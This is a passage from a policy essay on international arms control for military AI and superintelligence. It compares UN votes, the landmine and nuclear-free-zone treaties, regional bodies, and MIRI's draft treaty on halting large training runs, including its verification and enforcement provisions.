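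The Assembly cannot oblige states to disarm, but its votes have practical effects. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. This brought in countries outside the CCW. The military AI resolutions have also produced a report by the secretary-general and meetings in Geneva. A state that objects can stay away from these meetings but cannot cancel them.

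The requests to the CCW have also become stronger. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the First Committee called on states to negotiate one, with 163 states in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A month later in Geneva, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the other states could not use the vote to overrule it.

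### What an objection costs the other states

A voluntary declaration survives an objection because the objector doesn't sign and the others keep their text. They can also make the text more demanding without the objector's permission, as the REAIM hosts did. An objection does more damage when the objector has leverage over the others. The absence of the United States from the A Coruña declaration may have led other states not to sign, although the more demanding text could also explain the fall in signatures.

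Under the consensus rule, the majority makes concessions up front to win the objector's agreement. In Geneva, about 100 states gave up the deadline they wanted, the word "negotiate" and any mention of prohibitions. In return, Russia and the United States stayed in a process that neither had promised to complete. Rain Liivoja of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security called the decision one that nobody wanted but everyone could grudgingly live with.

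An objector that loses a majority vote carries on as before. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, described this difficulty in Geneva when he said that some countries have the power and some have the majority. The votes do show which states are in the minority, which matters more to governments that care about their reputation on military AI. India's change of position may be an example, though India has not said that the size of the majority influenced it.

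Unlike the other procedures, consensus ensures that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel will all have accepted the wording of any protocol the CCW may adopt. They could still decline to ratify it, but they could not say that others had written it against their wishes. The members banned blinding lasers this way in 1995, before any army depended on them. Autonomous weapons are already in use, so it may be too late to ban them that early.

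### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States have done so twice before. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on antipersonnel landmines but did not ban the weapons. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Norway started a similar process in 2007 after the CCW's members failed to agree on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The resulting treaty opened for signature in December 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty.

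The landmine treaty still had a large effect. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, and about a dozen still do. Known deaths and injuries each year fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but have since risen.

Some countries outside the treaty also showed restraint. The United States used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992, but it made returning to them more embarrassing. The cluster munition treaty had a similar effect on business. Textron, the last American manufacturer, ended production in 2016, after sales fell and banks and investors came under pressure to avoid the industry.

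The war in Ukraine showed the limits of both treaties. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines there since 2022, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the landmine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munition treaty. These governments had accepted the risk of giving up mines while Russia kept them, but the invasion made that risk look much larger.

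Neither treaty has collapsed, and both still restrain most of their members, though they failed in the war where the weapons mattered most. In December 2025, while these withdrawals were under way, 159 states voted for a UN resolution supporting the landmine treaty and only Russia voted against it. The members of the cluster munition treaty met in Laos in the autumn of 2026, according to *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026).

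The cluster munition treaty also made a weaker agreement harder to reach. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia, China and India, proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. The protocol might have led the largest owners to destroy many of their weapons, but about fifty states blocked it because they feared it would make the remaining ones legitimate. Smaller states can use the consensus rule too, and once they have a stricter treaty they have less reason to accept a compromise.

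### Would a treaty without the main military powers restrain autonomous weapons?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably achieve less than the landmine treaty if the same powers stayed out. For most large armies, mines were useful but replaceable. Autonomy is becoming more important to them because a drone that can find its own target keeps working after the enemy jams its radio link. A state that gave up autonomous weapons while its rival kept them could lose battles.

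Compliance would also be harder to check than it is for landmines. Governments can count mines and destroy them in front of witnesses, but a drone's autonomy may depend on software that its owner can change overnight. A News points out that public information often does not show how far a human was involved in a particular attack. The landmine treaty gained much of its influence from public disapproval of those who broke it, and people are less likely to condemn a violation they cannot identify.

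The two kinds of treaty also differ in the smallest group of members that makes them worth joining. The landmine treaty was worth joining even with few members, because a country that clears its mines makes its own fields safer whatever other countries do. A country that gives up autonomous weapons gains much less unless its likely enemies give them up too. Countries without a dangerous neighbor could join easily, but those with one would be under the same pressure as Finland and Poland.

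The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly decided by majority vote to negotiate, shows how little such an effort can achieve. By October 2025 it had 74 parties, none of which had nuclear weapons. It may strengthen opposition to nuclear weapons, but it has not removed any warheads.

Supporters can answer that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be useful even if it did not restrain the United States or Russia. The UN's human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals. Rules that prevented companies in a hundred countries from making or selling such weapons would slow their spread, even if the largest armies kept theirs. This is the best argument for going ahead, but it depends on some of the main exporters of armed drones joining, and the United States, Russia and Israel are all unlikely to do so.

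A narrower treaty would have a better chance. The Red Cross wants to prohibit only systems that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Many armies could easily accept a ban on unpredictable weapons, since they don't want weapons that might attack their own troops. They would find a ban on weapons that target people harder to accept.

The main reason to wait until 2028 is that the expert group might produce something binding that the main military powers accept. After Geneva this looks unlikely. The majority has to weigh that chance against how much autonomous weapons will spread in two years. States that want a treaty can keep attending the CCW while they prepare a text elsewhere, and the prospect of a stricter treaty might make the objectors in Geneva more willing to compromise.

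States that want a treaty can get around a blocked consensus without leaving the UN. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Five days later, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it with 154 votes in favor. China abstained, then joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 said it no longer intended to.

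## Regional bodies and limited agendas

Governments that cannot win over every state may still agree with their neighbors, or agree on a limited agenda that leaves out contested matters. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, began as an agreement among some of the region's states. Brazil and Argentina, the two countries in the region most capable of building a bomb, accepted its obligations only in 1994, after they had begun to inspect each other.

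### How Tlatelolco began without its most important members

Mexico led the negotiations after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how easily the region could become a nuclear battlefield. The amended text published by ABACC (2016), the Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency, bars members from testing, using, making or possessing nuclear weapons, or encouraging anyone else to do so. Brazil wanted these duties to start only after every state in the region and all the nuclear powers had accepted their parts of the treaty, while Mexico wanted them to bind each state as soon as it ratified.

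Article 28 set four conditions for the treaty to enter into force, but any state could waive some or all of them for itself. Every state in the region had to ratify, and outside countries with territories there, such as Britain and the Netherlands, had to keep those territories free of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers had to promise not to use or threaten to use such weapons against members, and the members had to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA. El Salvador joined Mexico in waiving conditions, and the treaty took effect on 22 April 1968, according to Military Wiki. Some sources instead give April 1969, when the treaty had enough members to set up its own agency.

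The treaty took the same approach to territory. In the original text, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the zone at first covers only the territory of states that the treaty already binds. Once all the conditions are met, it expands to include a much larger area of the western hemisphere. The early members could therefore start at once, and the consent of the others would still enlarge the zone.

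Without the waiver, Cuba alone could have kept the treaty out of force for 35 years, since it did not ratify until 2002. The waiver worked partly because most of the region's governments had no nuclear program to give up, so they lost little by joining before the others.

The drafters also planned for a new nuclear power emerging after the treaty covered the whole region. Any member that had insisted on promises from the nuclear powers could then suspend its obligations until the newcomer made the same promise. This clause is gentler than the withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban because it let a member respond to a new power without leaving the treaty.

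China made the promise in the 1970s, long before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had no reason to threaten Latin America and gave up no weapons, so the promise required almost no sacrifice.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

The list of members in *Treaty of Tlatelolco* shows that Brazil ratified in January 1968. Brazil did not waive any of the treaty's conditions for taking effect, so the treaty did not bind it until all of them were met. Argentina signed in 1967 but did not ratify. Redick (2017) notes that both countries also refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They claimed a right to peaceful nuclear explosions and secretly built uranium enrichment plants, which Argentina revealed in 1983 and Brazil in 1987.

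Relations between Argentina and Brazil had begun to improve by then. In 1979 the two countries settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. The two presidents then showed each other nuclear plants that their countries had kept secret.

At Foz do Iguaçu in November 1990, Argentina and Brazil created a common system of accounting for nuclear material, began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Agreement on Cooperation for the Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses*. They also undertook to work toward bringing the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, a participant recalled that in mid-1990 the two countries' nuclear commissions planned only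 to inspect each other's plants. Nobody had yet mentioned a joint agency or international inspectors.

A bilateral agreement in July 1991 created the joint agency, ABACC. Its Brazilian inspectors check Argentine sites, and its Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. That December the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a further agreement that opened all nuclear material in both countries to IAEA inspection. It entered into force in March 1994, and the IAEA would refer a violation of it to the UN Security Council, as NTI explains.

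Tlatelolco still needed changes. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018) describes how the two countries objected to special inspections at the request of other members because they thought these could cause conflicts. Amendments gave the IAEA sole authority over those inspections. Brazil and Argentina gave up peaceful nuclear explosions but kept the right to nuclear propulsion, which Brazil wanted for a submarine. The treaty took effect for Argentina in January 1994 and for Brazil that May. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

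*Regional Arrangements* (Marzo 2004) calls the bilateral agreement the basic step that brought both countries fully into the non-proliferation regime. Marzo was an ABACC officer, so he had reason to think well of it. The order of events supports him, but military rule ended before the inspections began, and its end probably did much to make them possible. Neither country seriously expected the other to attack, so revealing enough to prove compliance was less risky. The inspections then gave each side evidence that declarations could not have provided, and accustomed both nuclear establishments to foreign visitors before the IAEA arrived.

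### What ASEAN's members have agreed on AI

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has produced several texts on AI, but none provides for inspections like ABACC's. Its members lean toward different great powers. Singapore belongs to the international network of AI institutes, while Malaysia, Indonesia, Brunei and Vietnam have signed the agreement founding WAICO. ASEAN decides by consensus, so a text that obliged its members to favor Washington or Beijing would have little chance of adoption.

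ASEAN adopted its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in 2024. The guide advises companies on matters such as how much human involvement a system needs given the harm it could do, and it excludes military uses. In 2025 ASEAN added an expanded guide on generative AI and a roadmap for governments. In *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026), ASEAN's secretary-general called the original guide a "baseline standard". But companies can ignore this standard without breaking any ASEAN rule, and governments face no penalty for ignoring the roadmap.

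ASEAN's defense ministers addressed military AI separately in a February 2025 joint statement that encouraged responsible use and cooperation among their armed forces. The statement did not ban any weapon or give members a way to check on one another.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network could eventually do more. ASEAN's leaders announced it in a declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes the declaration as voluntary. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the leaders left the digital ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it. The ministers had endorsed the declaration by January 2026, and The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that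 Malaysia would host the secretariat.

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) lists research, training and work with outside partners among the network's tasks. These partners can include ASEAN's official dialogue partners, among them the United States, China, Russia and India. If American and Chinese specialists both helped a Southeast Asian team develop an evaluation method, the two powers could have a common measure before they negotiated a limit. ASEAN has not announced such a project, and the network cannot require a company to submit a model for testing.

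All four powers also attend ASEAN's wider defense forum, the ADMM-Plus, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The forum has brought their defense ministers together with ASEAN's since 2010. Its working groups organize exercises and exchanges on practical matters such as disaster relief, military medicine and cyber security. In 2018 the outside powers supported in principle ASEAN's voluntary guidelines for encounters between military aircraft.

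The forum's members avoid subjects that divide them because such disputes can block agreement. In 2015 the ministers failed to issue a joint declaration because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the South China Sea, although the working groups continued. The cyber security group would be a natural place to discuss attacks by AI agents, and India and Russia would take part, unlike in the talks between Washington and Beijing. But the ministers could agree only to exchange information or try out a procedure, since the forum has no authority to restrict anyone's weapons.

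### APEC in Gyeongju, Chengdu and Shenzhen

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has 21 members, including the United States, China, Russia and Taiwan. India has wanted to join since the 1990s but is still not a member.

APEC (2025) adopted an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 at its leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. The leaders encouraged members to review their own readiness for AI, train workers and officials, exchange policies and attract investment in data centers. They also acknowledged a new AI center that South Korea would pay for and run itself. Officials are to conduct yearly reviews, and a final one in 2030, of how well members spread the technology. The leaders repeatedly call for "secure" and "reliable" AI in the text but never use the word "safety".

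China chaired APEC in 2026 and hosted its digital ministers in Chengdu in July. The ministers expressed deep concern about online scams and acknowledged the risk of "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" (APEC, 2026). They encouraged members to share ways to deal with such risks and to support open-source projects with strong security, while accepting that members take different approaches to AI policy. At a forum the next day, APEC committed to holding policy dialogues on AI during meetings of its digital economy group, but the commitment set no standard for members to meet (APEC, 2026).

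The leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials, said that members had reached an important consensus on AI and had discussed its safe deployment, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. The final text offers little support for his claim of an important consensus. In the *Shenzhen Outlook*, APEC (2026) reaffirmed its "voluntary, non-binding" principles and praised the discussions held under the 2025 initiative. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) notes that the leaders said nothing about AI beyond this praise, although China had been expected to make it a priority.

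The ministers in Chengdu had warned against the misuse of "AI", but the leaders warned against the misuse of "digital and emerging technologies". Taiwan's delegation said that members were still arguing over terms, including "AI" and "SI", the night before the text was adopted, and that the dispute was not simply between the United States and China, according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). In September Washington and Beijing had each published its preferred term, but APEC's members needed a single text, so they chose words that committed nobody to either term.

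A limited agenda can shrink in this way, as each member strikes out what it dislikes and the members agree on what remains. Trump could accept the *Outlook*, despite his opposition to global regulation, because it imposes no controls. Still, APEC's leaders failed to agree on any text in 2018, during an earlier trade dispute between the United States and China, so even a thin text shows that the two powers wanted to keep the forum working.

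### The Council of Europe's exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, went further and wrote a binding treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, requires members to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have a system for assessing the risks of AI, offer remedies to people whose rights it violates, and consider whether to place a moratorium or ban on some uses.

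The 46 member states negotiated with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Two disputes threatened to keep important governments out. Several of these governments did not want an international treaty to cover their armed forces and intelligence services. The United States also resisted applying the same duties to private companies as to public authorities, while the EU was about to regulate companies in its AI Act.

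The negotiators excluded national defense from the convention and let members exempt activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Each member must apply the convention's duties to its public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, it can either apply the same duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures" that serve the convention's purpose. A government can therefore meet its obligations with measures much weaker than the EU's.

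With these exemptions, the negotiators got the signatures they wanted. The United States, Britain, the EU and Israel signed on the first day, along with Norway, Iceland and four other European countries. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

The negotiators made concessions that matter a great deal for AI safety. A government could train a dangerous model for its intelligence service and exempt it as a national security activity. A private laboratory would face only the requirements its own government chose to set. The negotiators also exempted most research and development on systems not yet in use, and some of the gravest accidents could happen at that stage. Members report to one another on what they have done, but no inspectors check the reports.

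The United States signed under Joe Biden, and the Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying. The Europeans therefore weakened the text partly for a government that may never be bound by it. They would have lost less by writing the full duties into the main text and letting reluctant states opt out by name, because those states could then have withdrawn their opt-outs one at a time. However, Washington might not have signed such a text, and its signature had some value in 2024, when it seemed to commit the leading AI power to common principles.

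China and India took no part in the negotiations. Once the convention is in force, they could be invited to join, but only with the unanimous consent of its members. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The convention therefore resembles a club of democracies, and its exemptions did not bring in a rising power.

### South Asia, where the rivalry crosses the region's border

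The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) has had a limited agenda since it was founded in 1985. Its charter requires unanimity and excludes "bilateral and contentious issues", chiefly to keep the conflict between India and Pakistan from paralyzing it, but the conflict has done so anyway. At the last summit, in Kathmandu in 2014, Pakistan held up agreements on road and rail links. India refused to attend the next one, planned for Islamabad in 2016, after gunmen killed Indian soldiers at Uri in Kashmir. SAARC's leaders have not held a summit since, and the association is in no position to negotiate on AI.

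Leaving contentious issues off SAARC's agenda did not help, because neither India nor Pakistan needed the organization enough to keep it apart from their quarrel. South Asian countries trade little with one another, so India lost almost nothing by staying away. India has since put more effort into BIMSTEC, a group of countries around the Bay of Bengal that does not include Pakistan.

India and Pakistan have done better with narrow agreements between themselves. In 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January. The exchanges continued through the Kargil war of 1999, and the two countries exchanged lists again in January 2026, eight months after their most serious fighting in decades. In 2005 they also agreed to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles.

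Both agreements have lasted, but neither has led to a limit on weapons, and they are so narrow that they leave dangerous gaps. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which the 2005 agreement did not cover because it applies only to planned tests of ballistic missiles. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to warn them at once, and India publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later. Any government planning an incident channel for AI should study this case, because a channel doesn't help if the side that has the accident doesn't use it.

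China is the main reason India and Pakistan could not settle their nuclear rivalry by themselves. Pakistan proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia at the UN in 1974, after India's first test. India rejected the proposal because it would have disarmed India but not China. The *SIPRI Yearbook 2025* puts India's arsenal at about 180 warheads, Pakistan's at 170 and China's at 600. India builds missiles that can reach Beijing, but these also enlarge the arsenal that Pakistan faces. China in turn measures its forces mainly against those of the United States.

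In Latin America, by contrast, Brazil and Argentina were each other's only serious rivals and both were inside the zone, so a regional agreement could cover the whole problem. India would face the same difficulty with AI as with nuclear weapons. If it accepted limits on military AI with Pakistan alone, it would fall further behind China. China has little reason to accept limits for the sake of South Asia while it competes with the United States.

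### Do narrow agreements lead to broader ones?

Supporters of limited agendas often rely on an idea from the study of European integration. David Mitrany argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that states should start by cooperating on practical tasks, which would gradually give them reasons to keep the peace. Ernst Haas, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), described how cooperation on coal and steel created pressure to cooperate on related matters, a process he called spillover. By the 1970s Haas doubted that his theory could predict where integration would go, even in Europe.

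A narrow agreement can let each rival learn how the other behaves when little is at stake. That may be enough to make a larger agreement possible, unless they are deadlocked.

The opposite claim is that a narrow agreement takes the place of a broader one. The usual example is the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in three environments. It ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, so governments came under less pressure to stop testing underground. Another 33 years passed before a comprehensive ban opened for signature. But the founders had already failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and it is hard to know whether continued fallout would have forced them to compromise.

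A narrow agreement can also remove an incentive that negotiators need for a later bargain. Suppose that an incident channel is worth 4 to Beijing and 1 to Washington, while inspections are worth -3 to Beijing and 5 to Washington. Beijing would accept the two together, for a net gain of 1. If the governments settle the channel first, Beijing has no reason to accept inspections afterwards, because it already has what it wanted. Starting with the channel makes sense only if using it would make Beijing less opposed to inspections, or if the two sides could not have agreed on the package. The second is quite likely given current relations.

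The experience of Brazil and Argentina supports both claims. Their mutual inspections led to a much broader commitment within a few years, but later helped them resist a further one. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked states to accept an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and neither country has done so. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to treat their regional system as an acceptable alternative to the protocol, for the time being, when members consider selling enrichment technology, which gave both countries a reason not to accept it.

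Whether agreements grew or stalled depended partly on what the parties did next. The founders of the 1963 test ban went on testing underground. Brazil and Argentina opened talks with the IAEA as soon as they had agreed to inspect each other, while the same presidents were in office, and their inspectors gathered new information at every visit. The United States and China will learn little about each other's most dangerous models from APEC's annual reviews, so even several years of reviews would not give either government much reason to trust the other to keep to a limit. Joint testing through ASEAN's network could give them more reason, if the members invited both powers and both agreed to take part.

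## Draft treaties on superintelligence and the states that stay out

No agreement between governments yet limits how powerful an AI model anyone may build, but researchers have drafted treaties that would. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a full text of fifteen articles with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

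The drafters concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today. They expect some states to stay out, and much of the draft covers what members would do about them.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can measure that ability before training a model, so the members would instead ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those of more than 10²². DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so companies had already passed the proposed limit by 2024. Companies could keep running the models they had before the agreement, but could retrain them only modestly.

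Inspectors can enforce such a limit only if they know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities open to inspection, although the owners would keep the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size would have to run for about a week to reach the monitored level and two years to reach the banned one. Members would also forbid research into better AI chips and training methods that need much less computing power, because both would make the limits easier to evade.

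An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit more members. Its decisions would require consensus, and only the Council could amend the text. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve, in person and in writing, every monitored training run in any member country. If India joined, an Indian university could not start such a run without signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

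Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects where AI capability lies and that a small council can act quickly. The draft avoids part of India's complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the founders accept the same training limit as everyone else. But they would keep the models they had already trained, and American and Chinese companies could go on selling products that no Indian company would be allowed to match. The 1963 test ban likewise bound every member to the same rules, but only after the founders had carried out hundreds of atmospheric tests.

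The consensus rule also weakens inspections. A party that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection, which requires the suspected state to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the drafters' model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates by letting the United States and China run their own intelligence operations and see everything that the agreement's technical staff collect. But if one vetoed an inspection, the other would still have to rely on satellites, informants and routine monitoring to judge what was happening inside the site.

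MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, suggests that the two governments start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Only after that would they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. In September the two governments agreed to open an incident channel, which is part of the second stage, though they had not yet made the joint promise.

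### What outsiders would gain by joining and risk by refusing

Sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, while sales to outsiders of AI chips and the machines that make them would be denied by default. Members would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometer or more advanced technology, a level the industry reached around 2011. These chips include the processors in ordinary phones and many cars, so the coalition could put pressure on an outsider's whole economy as well as its AI laboratories.

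A separate MIRI essay on states that stay out proposes more incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less toward monitoring. The coalition could ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies there could not undercut members' companies by ignoring the rules. As in Verdier's model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states that most want the forbidden technology would need the largest reward.

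The draft authorizes "protective actions" against any outsider that still tries to build superintelligence. Members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Any single member could act on "credible evidence", and the others would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action, but because it works by consensus, it could not condemn a strike by the United States or China without the attacker's consent.

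India lost nuclear trade by staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty did not authorize anyone to attack it. Under international law, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. To justify force against a state that stays out, draft treaties on superintelligence rely instead on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The article mentions only an armed attack, lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before one occurs, and calling a training run an imminent attack would stretch the argument further still. A rising power that refused to join would not keep its freedom of action, because the coalition would hold it to rules it had rejected. This gives it a stronger reason to object to the norm itself.

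### Would partial membership be enough?

MIRI maintains that "Partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", because a coalition that controls chips, factories and cloud computing can deter, detect and disrupt forbidden projects elsewhere. Scher and colleagues are more guarded in the draft itself. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they would probably lose their lead to the next country within a couple of years. Partial membership is enough only if the coalition can hold outsiders back for much longer than a couple of years.

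Control of chips is the strongest part of the case. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use. If these countries and China all took part, no outsider could produce competitive chips for many years, and the chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete. Two founders would also need the Netherlands, South Korea and some arrangement with Taiwan. The drafters would model that arrangement on the inspections that Taiwan accepts under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it is not a party.

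Chips that outsiders already own are a bigger problem. If 16 H100s can reach the limit in two years, 1,000 can reach it in about twelve days and 10,000 in little more than one day. The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably find a data center with 10,000 such chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. An outsider could therefore exceed the limit with an undetected cluster, despite export controls. It would still be a long way from superintelligence, because the drafters deliberately set the limit low. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, would take 1,000 chips more than three years, so export controls would still keep an outsider from catching up quickly.

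This advantage shrinks as training methods improve. The drafters use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. An outsider working alone would probably progress more slowly, since it would have fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments. At half the rate, the same reduction would take more than eight years. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by about as much as two years of typical progress, and members might have no warning of a similar discovery outside the coalition.

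AI systems can now help with this research, which makes the estimate more doubtful. The drafters did not think it obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so they concentrated on preventing new training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that coding agents have since become crucial to AI engineering. An outsider that had downloaded capable models before the agreement could use them to look for cheaper methods, and nobody could take the models back.

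Researchers can also move to states outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so a few emigrants could help such a state a great deal. The draft would require members to forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist prohibited research anywhere. MIRI also proposes that members pay former AI developers to do safer work, modeled on a center founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

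Nuclear history suggests that such measures reduce the risk without removing it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch supplier of enrichment technology, took centrifuge designs home in 1975 and became central to Pakistan's bomb program. Many AI researchers in the United States come from India or China, and an Indian engineer who goes home would not necessarily look like a defector. Democracies would find it hard to stop her because human rights law protects the right to leave a country, with exceptions for national security. But she would have much less to work with if the export controls worked.

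If chips, research and people all reached states outside the treaty, the members would have to rely on force. The drafters cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea do, and a threat to bomb their data centers would be either not credible or extremely dangerous. MIRI offers North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a country that defies its norms, but North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived four states acquiring nuclear weapons outside it, but by the drafters' own reasoning, the halt could not survive even one such failure.

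The members might also attack by mistake. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that governments will probably disagree about who is ahead. A coalition could bomb a data center that was doing nothing forbidden, much as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that no longer existed. But they argue that an unrestricted race would also make war more likely, because a state that fears falling permanently behind may strike first.

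Partial membership could therefore work for some years if the members included the United States, China and the countries that make the chips, and if the outsiders started with few chips. Most countries have few, but India is becoming harder to leave out each year. It has nuclear weapons, many engineers and a government program that subsidizes access to more than 30,000 AI processors. The founders could start without India, but they should not count on keeping it out for decades.

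### A two-state model of whether the members would stay

Even a well-designed halt fails if one of the two leading members prefers to race. In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple model to examine when neither member would prefer to race. They propose sealing an extra processor in with each AI chip, which could prove to other governments what the chip had computed or block forbidden work.

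In the model, two states are keeping an agreement worth 1 to each. If one cheats, the other finds out and both race. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability *p*; otherwise, the cheater wins with probability *q*. Cheating is therefore worth *W*(1 − *p*)*q*, and each state keeps the agreement as long as this is less than 1.

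In their main example, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. Cheating is then worth 1.35*q*, so the agreement holds as long as *q*, the cheater's chance of winning, is below about 0.74. Fast detection should make a higher chance rare.

This calculation is correct, but the paper makes a mistake in another. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if *p* is greater than 1/*W*. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/*W*, because even a certain winner gains nothing from racing once *W*(1 − *p*) falls below 1. When *W* is 1.5, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed one third, not the two thirds their formula gives, so the mistake makes agreements look harder to sustain than they are in the model.

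Aarne and Petrie are too optimistic about getting the leading state to sign. They say that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might still join, given plausible values. With the values in their own example it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the weaker state offered it concessions, as they also suggest.

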